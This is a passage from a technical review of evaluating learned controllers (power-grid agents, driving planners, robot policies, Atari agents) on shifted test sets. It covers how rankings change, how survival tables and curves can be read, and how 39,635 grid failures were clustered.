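Entrants to the NeurIPS competition could train against the opponent, unlike entrants to the WCCI competition. Omnes and colleagues suggest that this made the NeurIPS agents more robust. The scores are consistent with that, since zenghsh3, the WCCI agent, lost the most, but the researchers add that they can't be sure with only one strong agent from WCCI. Its larger loss could be due to training without attacks or to something else about the agent, and the scores can't distinguish the two.

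The later agents may also have been better overall. All three also beat zenghsh3 on the WCCI set, which has no opponent, by 6 to 16 points. Training against attacks might have helped them there, but so might several more months of work on the problem.

The teams and methods differed as well. Marot and colleagues mention that zenghsh3 came from Baidu, the company behind rl_agent, so that pair comes closest to a comparison within one team. But in the final week Baidu introduced evolutionary training, which makes random changes to the network's weights and keeps those that work. This raised its competition score by about 10 points, about a quarter of the 42-point gap between the two agents on the NeurIPS set. Nobody knows how much of the rest came from the opponent and how much from other improvements.

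Some agents with no learned policy did well against the opponent. The team in fifth place on the robustness track scored 41.38 with an expert system that simulated actions from a limited list. Huawei, the company behind binbinchen, built a similar expert agent before it trained a policy, and that agent scored 40 to 45. The organisers' expert system reached about 25, which is also above zenghsh3's 19.10. An agent can therefore reach twice zenghsh3's score without reinforcement learning against the opponent. Exposure to attacks may still be useful, since the designers of these systems may have chosen the actions with the opponent switched on. However, lujixiang came from the competition with the opponent and still lost 29 points.

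Omnes and colleagues then looked for more direct evidence in the agents' behaviour. Grid operators follow the "N-1" rule, under which the grid should keep working after the loss of any single component. The researchers ran agents through the 24 NeurIPS test weeks with the opponent switched off. At every step they simulated the loss of each of the ten attackable lines in turn, and gave line i a stability score $S_{i,t}$ of 1 if no other line became overloaded and 0 otherwise. They sorted the ten results from worst to best and added them up with rapidly falling weights:

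$$R_t = \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j\, S_{(j),t}, \qquad w_j = \exp\!\left(-\lambda\,\frac{j-1}{9}\right)$$

where $S_{(j),t}$ is the jth-lowest score. They set λ so that the worst 20% of lines, two out of ten, carry 95% of the weight. The worst line alone then carries about 78%, so a single dangerous line costs an agent more than three-quarters of the possible reward.

By this measure, rl_agent was the best prepared in almost every week. Losing any one of the ten lines was also less likely to cause an overload under rl_agent than under the line-reconnecting baseline. But binbinchen and lujixiang did about as well as that baseline, and zenghsh3 did slightly worse than all of them in most weeks.

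So only one of the three NeurIPS agents was clearly better prepared for attacks than a controller that does little more than reconnect lines. The measure doesn't cover what an agent does after losing a line, and Omnes and colleagues think the other two agents relied mostly on reacting well. If training against the opponent helped those two, it probably did so by improving their reactions.

To isolate the effect of the opponent, a team would train the same method with and without it, using several training seeds for each, and run every resulting agent on both test sets. With $\bar J$ for the average score, the quantity of interest is

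$$\left[\bar J_{\text{no attacks}} - \bar J_{\text{attacks}}\right]_{\text{trained without}} - \left[\bar J_{\text{no attacks}} - \bar J_{\text{attacks}}\right]_{\text{trained with}}$$

The result would be clearly positive if agents trained without the opponent lost more when it appeared than agents trained with it. Both groups would have the same team, method and amount of training, so none of these could explain the difference. The section on retraining discusses other studies that come closer to this design.

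### Rankings that held

Agents' rankings don't always change on a second test set. Marot and colleagues report that the same four teams led both tracks of the NeurIPS competition in the same order, although the adaptability track used a larger grid and changed the energy mix instead of cutting lines.

| Team | Robustness track | Adaptability track |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 59.26 | 51.06 |
| Huawei | 46.89 | 49.32 |
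| State Grid of China | 44.62 | 49.26 |
| Geirina | 43.16 | 42.70 |

This is weaker evidence of robust agents than it looks, because teams submitted a separate agent for each track. For the robustness track Huawei submitted a learned policy, and for the adaptability track it submitted the expert system described earlier. The teams' skill and resources carried over between tracks. Huawei also kept second place on the adaptability track by only 0.06 points.

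The organisers got a better test of individual agents by moving from the validation weeks to the final test weeks, which they drew from the same distribution. The best teams kept their order and scored similarly on both sets, except for UN_aiGridOp, which had won a prize round on the validation weeks but lost about 10 points on the test weeks. The organisers attributed the drop to overfitting. Rankings are more likely to hold on new weeks of the same kind than after a change such as a different opponent, so a team needs a second test set of each kind.

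### Driving planners on ordinary and rare scenarios

A driving planner decides where a vehicle should go, given the positions of everything around it. Researchers often score planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios from the nuPlan collection of recorded city driving. A planner can handle most of these scenarios by staying in its lane and keeping a safe distance.

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduces interPlan, a harder test set made by altering nuPlan scenarios. The alterations add construction zones, crashed cars, parked vehicles and jaywalkers, or move the goal so that the vehicle has to change lanes. The set has 80 scenarios, ten of each of eight types. All eight planners tested did much worse on interPlan. GameFormer, a learned planner, scored 75 on Val14 and 11 on interPlan, while a simple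 rule-based planner scored 77 and 31.

PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, came first on both sets, scoring 92 on Val14 and 42 on interPlan, even though its designers gave it no way to change lanes. It never reached the goal lane in the three groups of lane-change scenarios, but still scored 62 in each by driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. A planner can therefore stay at the top of the ranking while being unable to do part of the job. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that even perfect predictions of other vehicles' movements raised PDM-Closed's interPlan score only from 42.5 to 47.0.

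*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* adds a planner trained with PPO by self-play, in which one policy controls every vehicle. The planner scored 67 on Val14, far behind PDM-Closed with 92. On interPlan it scored 42.1 and PDM-Closed scored 41.7, which is a tie given that there were only 80 scenarios.

The same study includes a much larger comparison, using 1,000 Waymo scenes picked at random and another 1,000 picked for how much the vehicles interact, judged by features such as crossing paths, near misses and nearby traffic. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. The table shows results for five of the eight kinds of surrounding traffic.

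| Surrounding traffic | Random scenes, PDM-Closed | Random scenes, PPO | Interactive scenes, PDM-Closed | Interactive scenes, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based drivers | 63.9 | 58.1 | 24.1 | 45.1 |
| Replayed human recordings | 56.9 | 53.4 | 20.7 | 37.1 |
| Model that imitates humans | 61.1 | 56.8 | 30.4 | 47.2 |
| PPO policy from self-play | 67.1 | 64.6 | 29.2 | 59.5 |
| Cautious learned drivers | 47.7 | 52.3 | 8.4 | 40.1 |

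With the first four kinds of traffic, PDM-Closed led on random scenes, but PPO led by a wide margin on interactive ones. The PPO figures are averages over three training seeds, whose scores varied by only about one to three points, so the reversal is real. With cautious drivers, and with the three kinds of traffic not shown, PPO led on both sets. A tester who used only one traffic model might have seen no reversal.

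The scenes come from recordings of human drivers, who got through the original situations. However, the way the researchers chose the interactive scenes puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage. Their formula halves a scene's interaction score unless the route needs a turn or a lane change, so the chosen scenes often require something that PDM-Closed can't do. The test is fair for a car that will drive in such traffic, but it gives little indication of how often the weakness would matter on ordinary roads.

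*RAD-LAD* (2026) reports a more direct case of selection, in which the nuPlan set Test14-Hard was filtered for scenarios where PDM-Closed fails. Any planner will tend to look bad on a collection of its own failures, and a competitor with different weaknesses will look better by comparison. However, RAD, a rule-based planner that can change lanes, beat PDM-Closed on Val14 as well as by 5 points on Test14-Hard, so the selection did not create its lead.

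*nuPlan-R* (2025) reports that rule-based planners also scored lower when researchers replaced nuPlan's simple simulated drivers with more reactive ones, as did a planner that combines rules with learning.

Paired routes give a cleaner comparison than two separate collections of scenes. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) made 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. The routes in each pair share the same location, road and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a road completely blocked by trucks. They tested seven learned models, each with three evaluation seeds. The table gives success rates for the four strongest and, for reference, a rule-based planner.

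| Planner | Ordinary routes | Altered routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Rule-based reference | 97.0% | 95.3% |

PlanT 2.0 led the learned models on ordinary routes but came second to TransFuser++ on the altered ones. The new order is uncertain because the gap of 3 percentage points is about three routes, but PlanT 2.0 more clearly lost its lead.

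The reference planner shows that nearly all the altered routes are drivable, so difficulty can't explain much of the drop. However, the researchers extended the planner's rules to cover the new situations, and it receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator. PlanT 2.0 also receives exact positions and still lost 27 percentage points, so poor perception doesn't explain its drop.

The size of the drop depended heavily on what the researchers changed. On a score that combines success with driving quality, the four models lost an average of 54% when a route required unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping and waiting at a blocked road. They lost 34% when they had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles and 7% when they only had to brake for something that looked different. A second test set with more braking scenarios and fewer blocked roads would have made the same models look much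 more robust.

### Robot policies on altered benchmarks

LIBERO is a widely used set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Many of the policies tested on it are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most learn by imitating demonstrations, so their failures are better evidence about learned controllers in general than about reinforcement learning.

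The standard LIBERO test hardly counts as held-out. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from imperceptible shifts in the objects' starting positions. They built a second test set by changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the background, while keeping every task physically possible. Three well-known models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, had succeeded more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, but nearly always failed when the objects' positions or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks with changed positions, where the other two scored zero.

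These results left open whether any policy could do better. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since trained one that does, in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*. Their policy is a language model that reasons in writing before each movement. They trained it only on LIBERO, using reinforcement learning without demonstrations, and compared it with published results for π0.5.

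| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO: different task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO: objects swap positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO: reworded instruction | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| LIBERO-PRO: objects look different | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO: average of the four | 53.3% | 62.1% |

π0.5 led the reasoning model by 22.5 points on LIBERO but trailed it by 8.8 points on LIBERO-PRO. When π0.5 had to do a new task in a familiar scene, it completed fewer than 1% of episodes. The reasoning model completed 57% of the same episodes, so at least that many were feasible.

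Which model scores higher overall depends on how often the test uses each kind of change. On the two kinds that require a different movement, the reasoning model averages 57% and π0.5 averages 11%. On the two that leave the original movement correct, the reasoning model averages 67% and π0.5 averages 96%. LIBERO-PRO's average weights the two groups equally, but π0.5 would score higher if fewer than about 38% of the episodes required a different movement. It might therefore be a reasonable choice for a workshop where objects always sit in the same place.

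The ranking held on LIBERO-Plus, another altered version, whose 10,030 variants mostly change what the robot sees, such as the camera angle, lighting and sensor noise. π0.5 fell by 11.2 points there and the reasoning model by 12.2, so π0.5 kept its lead. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another policy, ABot-M0, also fell, from 96.75% on LIBERO to 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. If Tang and colleagues had used only LIBERO-Plus, they would have concluded that π0.5 was better in every respect.

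This comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the reversal, because the policies also differ in their underlying model, their training data and whether they reason before moving. The comparison between the grid agents has the same weakness. Tang and colleagues suggest only that the contrast between imitation and reasoning may be responsible.

A study with real robots keeps more of these factors constant. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, trained the same model, π0.5, in three ways to pick up and place an object. One version imitated only real demonstrations, another imitated both real and simulated ones, and a third imitated both and then practised in simulation with reinforcement learning. On the ordinary test, they succeeded in 72%, 69% and 81% of trials. With 64 trials each, these differences could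 be due to chance. The researchers then tested all three with new kinds of objects and with new starting poses for the arm. In both cases, the version trained only on real demonstrations got much worse, while the one with reinforcement learning lost the least and did best. The second test therefore separated the three methods, which the ordinary test could not do. The study trained only one policy per method, so another training run might have given a different result.

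### Atari agents on slightly easier games

On the grid and in driving, the second set was usually harder, and researchers needed a reference controller to show how much. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided much of this problem by making games easier. They wrote HackAtari, a program that alters an Atari game by changing values in its memory while it runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Pong, they made the opposing paddle stand still while the ball travelled towards the agent. Other changes affect only appearance or alter the layout slightly, such as moving the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one to three pixels.

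They tested agents trained with several standard algorithms on 17 original games and about 30 variations, with at least 30 episodes for each agent and game. Performance fell for every type of agent. Added difficulty is unlikely to explain much of the loss, since an agent that has learned to cross a road full of traffic should have no trouble crossing an empty one.

To check that the variations were no harder, the researchers recruited 128 people. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played a variation for 15 minutes. People mostly kept or improved their scores.

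This is good evidence that the variations are playable, but it exaggerates the contrast with the agents in two ways. People could keep learning during the test and had practised for up to half an hour before they reached the variation, whereas the agents' policies were fixed. For the human study, the researchers also chose variations on which most agents did worse, so the study doesn't show how people and agents would compare on a random selection. With 15 games and 128 people, each game had only about nine players.

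The drops also varied between agents. Agents trained with the IMPALA algorithm used a more elaborate network than the others and still scored above expert human level on average in the variations. SCoBots, which work from a list of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image, had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. Both results suggest that an agent's design matters more here than the choice among standard learning algorithms.

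## Reading the results scenario by scenario

In the driving and robot tests above, the ranking of the controllers often depended on which scenarios the test contained. Averaging the scenarios into one number hides this. A survival table instead has a row for each scenario and a column for each agent, and each cell shows how long that agent lasted in that scenario.

### Building a survival table

The tester runs every agent on the same scenarios with the same environment seeds, and records the last step each run reached and whether it ended in a failure or at the time limit. Dividing that step by the scenario's length gives the percentage of the scenario the agent completed. The results table also needs columns for the do-nothing baseline and for anything the tester knew about each scenario in advance, such as its month.

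Here is an invented example with ten test weeks.

| Week | Do-nothing | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12% | 10% | 82% |
| February | 15% | 10% | 82% |
| March | 20% | 100% | 82% |
| April | 30% | 100% | 82% |
| May | 60% | 100% | 82% |
| June | 70% | 100% | 82% |
| July | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| September | 45% | 100% | 82% |
| October | 25% | 100% | 82% |
| November | 13% | 100% | 82% |
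| Average | 39% | 82% | 82% |

Agents A and B have the same average, but A completes eight weeks and B completes none. On a real grid, B would cause a blackout every week.

The do-nothing column helps explain individual failures. In January, agent A collapsed sooner than an unattended grid, so its actions probably made things worse. In July, an unattended grid lasted all week but agent B had a blackout, which suggests that its actions caused the failure.

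B's ten blackouts also all happen at the same point, 82% of the way through the week, which is late Saturday afternoon if each week starts at midnight on Monday. This suggests a single cause, and one repair might let B complete all ten weeks. An engineer has less evidence for diagnosing A's two failures.

Some runs end for reasons unrelated to the grid. Marot and colleagues report that in the 2020 competition, an agent received a score of −100 if it used more than 30 minutes of computing time on the evaluation server. The table should distinguish such timeouts from blackouts, since faster code would fix a timeout.

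A controller can come close to failing in a scenario it completes. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) describe a controller that finished a three-week scenario after briefly pushing one line above 120% of its limit. Van der Sar and colleagues record the percentage of time steps with an overloaded line, which helps them compare agents that survive for similar lengths of time. A tester could add this percentage to each cell.

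### Completion rates and group averages

Average survival time combines how often an agent fails with how long it lasts when it does. If c is the completion rate and $\bar T_{\text{failed}}$ is the average share of the scenario that failed runs lasted, the overall average is

$$\bar T = c + (1-c)\,\bar T_{\text{failed}}$$

For agent A this is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, and for agent B it is 0 + 1 × 0.82.

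The two measures can rank real agents differently. Van der Sar and colleagues tested a rule that returns substations to their original layout when the lines are lightly loaded. They trained agents with the rule, then ran them with and without it.

| | Episodes completed | Average survival | Average survival of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule switched off for the test | 59.6% | 74.6% | 37% |
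| Rule kept for the test | 56.8% | 77.1% | 47% |

The last column is calculated from the formula. With the rule, the agents completed slightly fewer episodes but lasted longer in those they failed. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, but a team would have kept the rule if it looked only at average survival and dropped it if it looked only at completion.

Completion matters more on a grid, but it can't distinguish between agents that all fail. When van der Sar and colleagues added an opponent, none of their agents completed a single episode, but their survival times differed. A greedy agent, which simulates every available action and picks the best, lasted 9.0% of the episode on average, compared with 5.7% for a learned agent and 1.9% for the do-nothing baseline.

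A tester can also average the results within each group of scenarios and report the lowest average, called the worst-group average. In the invented example, A survives on average for 55% of the week in the four weeks from November to March, and for the whole week in the other six. B averages 82% in both groups, so it has the better worst-group average. But A completes half of the winter weeks and B completes none, so the worst-group completion rate is the safer figure for a grid.

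The worst group often looks bad by luck, especially when the groups are small. Suppose a controller has a 25% chance of failing in any week of the year, and a test includes two weeks from each month. The probability that it fails both weeks in at least one month is

$$1 - \left(1 - 0.25^2\right)^{12} \approx 54\%$$

More than half of such tests would therefore include a month with no completed weeks, even though all months are equally hard. A tester can reduce this problem by choosing a few large groups before seeing the results.

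### Survival curves

A table of hundreds of scenarios is too long to read, so a survival curve summarises one agent's column. It plots S(t), the share of scenarios in which the agent is still running after time t. It starts at 100% and drops at each failure. The curve is the performance profile described earlier, applied to survival times.

If an agent reaches the end of a week, the tester knows only that it lasted at least that long. Statisticians call such a run right-censored. It counts as surviving up to the time limit and adds no failure to the curve. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) treats language-model agents that reach the end of a 20-step task the same way.

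When every scenario has the same time limit, S(t) is simply the percentage of runs still going. When the limits vary, the tester needs the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of failures at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number of runs still under way just before it. Suppose a tester has ten scenarios, but the data for four of them stops after three days. Two runs fail on day 2, and the four short scenarios then end without a failure. Of the four runs that remain, one fails on day 5. The estimated chance of surviving the week is 8/10 × 3/4 = 60%. Counting the short runs as completed weeks would give 70%, which is too high. Leaving them out would give 50%, which is too low because it ignores four runs that got safely through the first three days. The estimate assumes that the short scenarios are no harder or easier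 than the rest.

The area under the curve up to the time limit τ equals the average survival time, counting completed runs as τ:

$$\int_0^{\tau} S(t)\,dt = \mathbb{E}\left[\min(T,\tau)\right]$$

T is the time at which the agent would eventually fail. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, proposed this average for clinical trials in which a treatment's effect on the risk of death changes over time.

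Dmitruka and Freivalds report enough data to draw curves. They trained a neural-network policy with PPO on a 14-substation grid, then trained a small decision tree to imitate it. They tested both on 100 held-out episodes, each three weeks (6,048 steps) long.

| Agent | Still running after 1 week | After 2 weeks | After 3 weeks | Mean steps | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 26 | 8 | 3 | 1,584 | 1,087 |
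| PPO | 72 | 53 | 37 | 3,884 | 4,549 |
| Decision tree | 85 | 72 | 59 | 4,728 | 6,048 |

The decision tree's median is the full episode length, even though it had a blackout in 41 of the 100 scenarios. Once an agent completes more than half of its scenarios, the median gives no further information about its failures, but the mean still uses every run. The area under straight lines joining PPO's weekly points is about 3,900 steps, close to its recorded mean.

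The steepness of a curve depends on the hazard, the chance that an agent that has survived so far will fail in the next period. PPO failed in 28% of its episodes in the first week, 26% of those remaining in the second and 30% in the third. For the decision tree, the figures were 15%, 15% and 18%. A constant hazard produces an exponential decline, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains. Applying the first week's hazard to all three weeks would have predicted completion rates of 37% for PPO and 61% for the tree. The actual rates were 37% and 59%.

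A completion rate therefore means little without the length of the test. PPO completes 72% of one-week tests, which extrapolates to only 37% of three-week tests if the hazard stays constant. But some controllers become less reliable the longer they run. Agent B has no failures until Saturday, so a five-day test would have shown none.

The curves of A and B cross. A's falls to 80% on the first day and stays there, while B's stays at 100% until Saturday and then drops to zero. The areas under the two curves are equal over a week, but B would have the higher average survival over half a week, and A almost certainly would over two weeks. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* warns that the difference in average survival can change sign when curves cross. Anyone comparing such agents should plot both curves and explain their choice of time limit.

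Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, found a similar disagreement when comparing four policies that move objects between bins with a real robot arm. His curves show the time taken to succeed, so they rise instead of falling. He treats a timeout as censored, because the robot might still have finished, but assigns an infinite time when the robot can't recover an object. The ACT policy ranked third by average capped time, but first by the probability of beating a human operator in a randomly chosen pair of attempts.

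Arkhangelskiy tests whether two policies differ at all by using the largest vertical distance between their curves. He calculates it separately for each type of object and averages the results, so that one object's difficulty doesn't mask a difference on another. The test can detect a difference between crossing curves even when their averages match, as with A and B, where the largest distance is 80 percentage points. But the distance doesn't indicate which policy is better, so the tester still has to decide whether early or late failures matter more.

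A curve also doesn't show how different agents performed on the same scenario. Three scenarios from the decision-tree study allow that comparison. In one, the do-nothing agent collapsed at about step 500, PPO at about 3,700 and the tree at about 4,800. In another, the tree completed the episode after the near miss described above. In the third, all the agents failed at about the same time, which led Dmitruka and Freivalds to suggest that some cases may need a wider choice of actions or longer planning.

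### The 2020 heatmaps

The L2RPN organisers published their survival tables as heatmaps, coloured from red for an early blackout to green for a completed week. Each track's heatmap had 24 rows, two for each month, with columns for the do-nothing baseline and the top three agents. During the competition, entrants also received survival times for each validation week.

In some weeks all the agents did equally well, in some only one or two succeeded, and in some they all failed. In the robustness track, every agent failed to complete the same nine of the 24 weeks, so completing all the others would have given a completion rate of 62.5%. No agent earned the extra points for saving energy, so each completed week earned 80 points, and fifteen completed weeks would average 50 points over the whole test. The winner, rl_agent, scored 59.26, so at least nine of its points came from weeks that ended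 in a blackout.

Agents left seven of the ten test weeks between November and March unfinished, compared with two of the other 14. If season made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. That figure is somewhat too low, because it uses a definition of winter that fits the results, and weeks in the same month may share conditions. But there is also a physical explanation for the difference, since higher demand in winter leaves less spare capacity on the lines.

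The organisers then inspected the unfinished weeks on both tracks and judged whether a better controller could have survived them.

| Judgement | Robustness track | Adaptability track |
|---|---|---|
| Tough but feasible with topology changes alone | 4 (January, April, October, November) | |
| Feasible only with redispatching as well | 3 (February, March, December) | |
| Very tough but possible, remedy not specified | | 4 |
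| Apparently impossible | 2 (November, December) | 3 (October, two in November) |

By this count, a better controller could have completed 11 of the 16 unfinished weeks. The other five are the three adaptability weeks that started overloaded and the two robustness weeks that seemed to need measures outside the rules.

These judgements are uncertain, as one of the December weeks shows. The organisers listed it as nearly impossible, but studied it in detail because rl_agent had lasted longer there than the other agents. At 6 a.m. on 11 December, the opponent cut a very high-voltage line supplying much of the demand in one corner of the grid. Over the next four hours, rl_agent made 20 changes, some in sequences that the organisers considered too complex for a human operator to work out. It survived that attack but failed after a later one, which the organisers thought a human could probably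 have handled. If so, the attack that ended the run was survivable, and the week was impossible only if something worse came afterwards.

Readers can also use the heatmaps to check the competition score. According to Marot and colleagues, an agent that fails a few steps before the do-nothing baseline can lose up to 20 points in a scenario, even though the two survive for nearly the same time. A 20-point loss lowers a 24-week average by 0.8 points, far more than the 0.06 points between second and third place in the adaptability track. The organisers suggested softening the scale near zero.

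### Running each week thirty times

The 2020 heatmaps show one result per agent and week, but the opponent's attacks vary with the environment seed. *Managing power grids through topology actions* repeated the 24 robustness test weeks with 30 seeds when comparing a learned agent, based on Huawei's 2020 entry, with several rule-based ones.

| Agent | Mean score | Lowest seed | Highest seed |
|---|---|---|---|
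| Learned agent | 49.12 | 41.82 | 58.69 |
| Best rule-based agent | 48.90 | 41.80 | 58.23 |
| Huawei's original rule-based agent | 38.44 | 30.46 | 47.42 |
| Organisers' expert system | 26.45 | 16.95 | 35.96 |

The learned agent's score varied by 17 points although its policy and the weeks stayed the same. On the 2020 leaderboard, its best run would have come second and its worst fifth. The comparison is rough because the study used a later version of the simulator, but it shows how much a ranking from a single run can depend on the timing and targets of the attacks.

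The learned agent completed all 30 runs in only four of the 24 weeks, two in May and two in July. Readers can't tell this from its average score, because an agent can earn 49 points with partial credit and occasional completions. Even when the agent completes all 30 runs of a week, its failure rate against new attacks in that week could plausibly be as high as about 9.5%.

Every agent did worse in the weeks from November to March. This only partly supports the pattern in the 2020 heatmaps, because the study used the same 24 weeks. It shows that the difficulty persists across different attacks and agents, but testing whether the pattern extends beyond those weeks would require new winter and summer weeks.

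The study charts each agent's average survival time in each week, and the problem with A and B can recur within a single bar. An agent that averages half a week over 30 runs may fail on Thursday every time, or it may complete 15 runs and fail immediately in the other 15. The first pattern suggests that something in the week causes the failures, while the second suggests that the attacks do. When runs are repeated, each cell of a survival table should therefore include the number of completed runs as well as the average or median survival time.

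Later studies of a larger grid have summarized results differently. *HUGO* (2024) takes the median survival time over all the runs of each week, then the median of those medians across weeks, so unusual runs don't have much influence. The choice of summary can change how far apart two agents appear. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), which used 20 seeds, the ordinary median over all runs was 1,014 steps for a greedy agent and 1,026 for a learned one, a difference of one hour. The medians of the weekly medians were 1,280 and 1,468, a difference of nearly 16 hours. Neither summary shows how an agent does in its worst weeks, which are the ones a grid operator most needs to know about.

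### Sorting 39,635 failures

In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) looked for common patterns in a much larger collection of failures. They used the 118-substation grid from the 2022 competition, which includes an opponent, and ran three agents ten times on each of 1,662 weeks.

The first agent, the baseline, did nothing. The second was a learned agent that changed one substation at a time when a line reached 95% of its limit. The third added a search for good overall topologies, which began when the busiest line reached 85%. Of nearly 50,000 runs, 39,635 failed.

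For each failure, the researchers compared the state of the grid one step before the end with its state at the start of the week. They used 13 measurements, including the number of disconnected lines, the number of changed substations and the relative changes in demand and generation. They combined these into six variables that kept 85% of the variation, then used k-means, a standard algorithm, to group similar failures. They chose five groups because adding more improved the statistical fit only a little, and named each group after its most distinctive feature.

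| Distinctive feature before failure | Do-nothing | Learned agent | Learned agent with topology search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many changed substations | 1,573 (10%) | 7,191 (61%) | 6,676 (58%) |
| Disconnected lines | 9,225 (56%) | 1,360 (12%) | 1,424 (12%) |
| Lower demand in parts of the grid | 4,345 (26%) | 2,239 (19%) | 2,508 (22%) |
| Heavier flow on lines | 1,153 (7%) | 784 (7%) | 752 (7%) |
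| Sharp rise in generation | 178 (1%) | 121 (1%) | 106 (1%) |
| All failures | 16,474 | 11,695 | 11,466 |
| Share of all runs that failed | 99% | 70% | 69% |

The do-nothing baseline failed mostly with several lines disconnected, while the learned agents failed mostly after changing many substations. Each agent ran the same number of times on the same weeks, so the failure counts are comparable as well as the percentages. Compared with the baseline, the learned agents had about 7,800 fewer failures with several lines disconnected, but over 5,000 more with many substations changed.

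This doesn't show that the topology changes caused the failures. The learned agents change substations to relieve overloads, so many substations will already have changed by the time an agent fails. The agents also reconnect lines automatically, which leaves fewer lines disconnected. To find out whether the changes were harmful, a tester would need to know how many substations the same agents had changed at the same point in runs they survived.

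The group names can also be misleading for individual failures because they describe the average member of each group. The do-nothing baseline never changes a substation, yet 1,573 of its failures are in the "Changed Topology" group. The algorithm assigns each failure to the group it most resembles across all the measurements, so a failure can be placed there because of its other features.

The groups also differed in how quickly failures came. The median time to failure was about half a day among failures with a sharp rise in generation, and 496 steps, or nearly two days, in the changed-substations group. The longer time may simply reflect which agents are in that group, since the learned agents last longer than the baseline.

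In 4,057 failures, about a tenth of the total, the opponent had just cut the line between substations 21 and 22 or was about to cut it. Once the line was cut, nearby consumers had to draw their power through a few remaining lines, which overloaded and started a cascading failure in less than three steps. Lehna and colleagues concluded that failure was certain because the agents could not reduce demand. They called this a design error in the test and suggested that future versions let agents cut off some consumers.

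The do-nothing agent failed 1,367 times, the learned agent 1,312 times and the agent with the topology search 1,378 times. These nearly equal counts fit the conclusion that skill made no difference, but they can't rule out redispatching power plants as a remedy, because none of the three agents could do that. The argument that there was no remedy rests mainly on the layout of the grid, where only one power plant supplies the area.

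Without these runs, the learned agents' failure rates would fall only slightly, from about 70% to 68% and from 69% to 66%, so most of their failures had other causes.

The study used the competition's training weeks, so its failure rates don't measure how well the learned agents generalise. The researchers also found the five groups by searching the same failures they then described. A fairer test is whether the groups help predict failures in weeks that weren't used to find them. Lehna and colleagues didn't test the groups this way, but they did use held-out weeks to test a separate model that predicts whether a run is within five steps of failing. They assigned whole weeks to training and test sets before fitting the model, and it distinguished failing from surviving runs 87% of the time. It was equally accurate on weeks from the competition's validation set.

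### When the agents define the difficulty

Testers often call a scenario hard when agents fail in it. That is reasonable for choosing cases to study, but it makes some conclusions circular. If "hard" means that all the tested agents failed, their poor results on hard scenarios follow from the definition. The list of hard scenarios also depends on which agents were tested. If rl_agent had not entered the 2020 competition, any week that only it completed would have counted as unfinished.

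One alternative is to grade the scenarios by difficulty with a separate agent before the test. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) ran a greedy expert agent on 1,000 scenarios and counted how many actions it took in each. The study sorted the scenarios into ten groups of 100 by this count, then split each group into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. This gave the three sets a similar mix of difficulty, and the learned agents under test did not affect the grades.

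The grades still depend on the greedy agent, as the 2019 competition's difficulty groups depended on its baselines. If the greedy agent had a blackout on the first morning, it would take few actions, so a very hard week could look easy.

Measurements of the scenario itself, such as peak demand, the number of planned outages and the share of wind power, don't depend on the agent. They may predict difficulty less well than measurements that do, but a tester can calculate them before running any agent and reuse them for new agents.

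A single run is also a poor basis for calling a scenario hard. If an agent fails a week in half of its runs, a single test will show a failure half the time. Suppose a team collects all the weeks its agent failed, retrains the agent and runs the same weeks again with new seeds. The agent will succeed in some of them even if the retraining achieved nothing, because the original failures were partly bad luck. Running the old agent on those weeks with the same new seeds shows how much of the improvement would have happened without the retraining.

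## Finding out why a policy failed

A survival table records where a policy failed, and clusters of grid failures describe the state of the network just before the blackout, but neither gives the cause. Two policies can lead to blackouts in the same week for different reasons and need different fixes.

Before looking for a cause, the tester should rerun the failed week with several environment seeds to check that the failure repeats. Logging which part of the controller chose each action also helps, because a hand-written rule or a bad forecast can cause a blackout even when the policy is sound. If neither caused the failure, the problem is probably in what the policy learned.

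Most of the evidence on causes comes from games and small mazes, where researchers can build in one known flaw and watch what happens.

### Memorised action sequences

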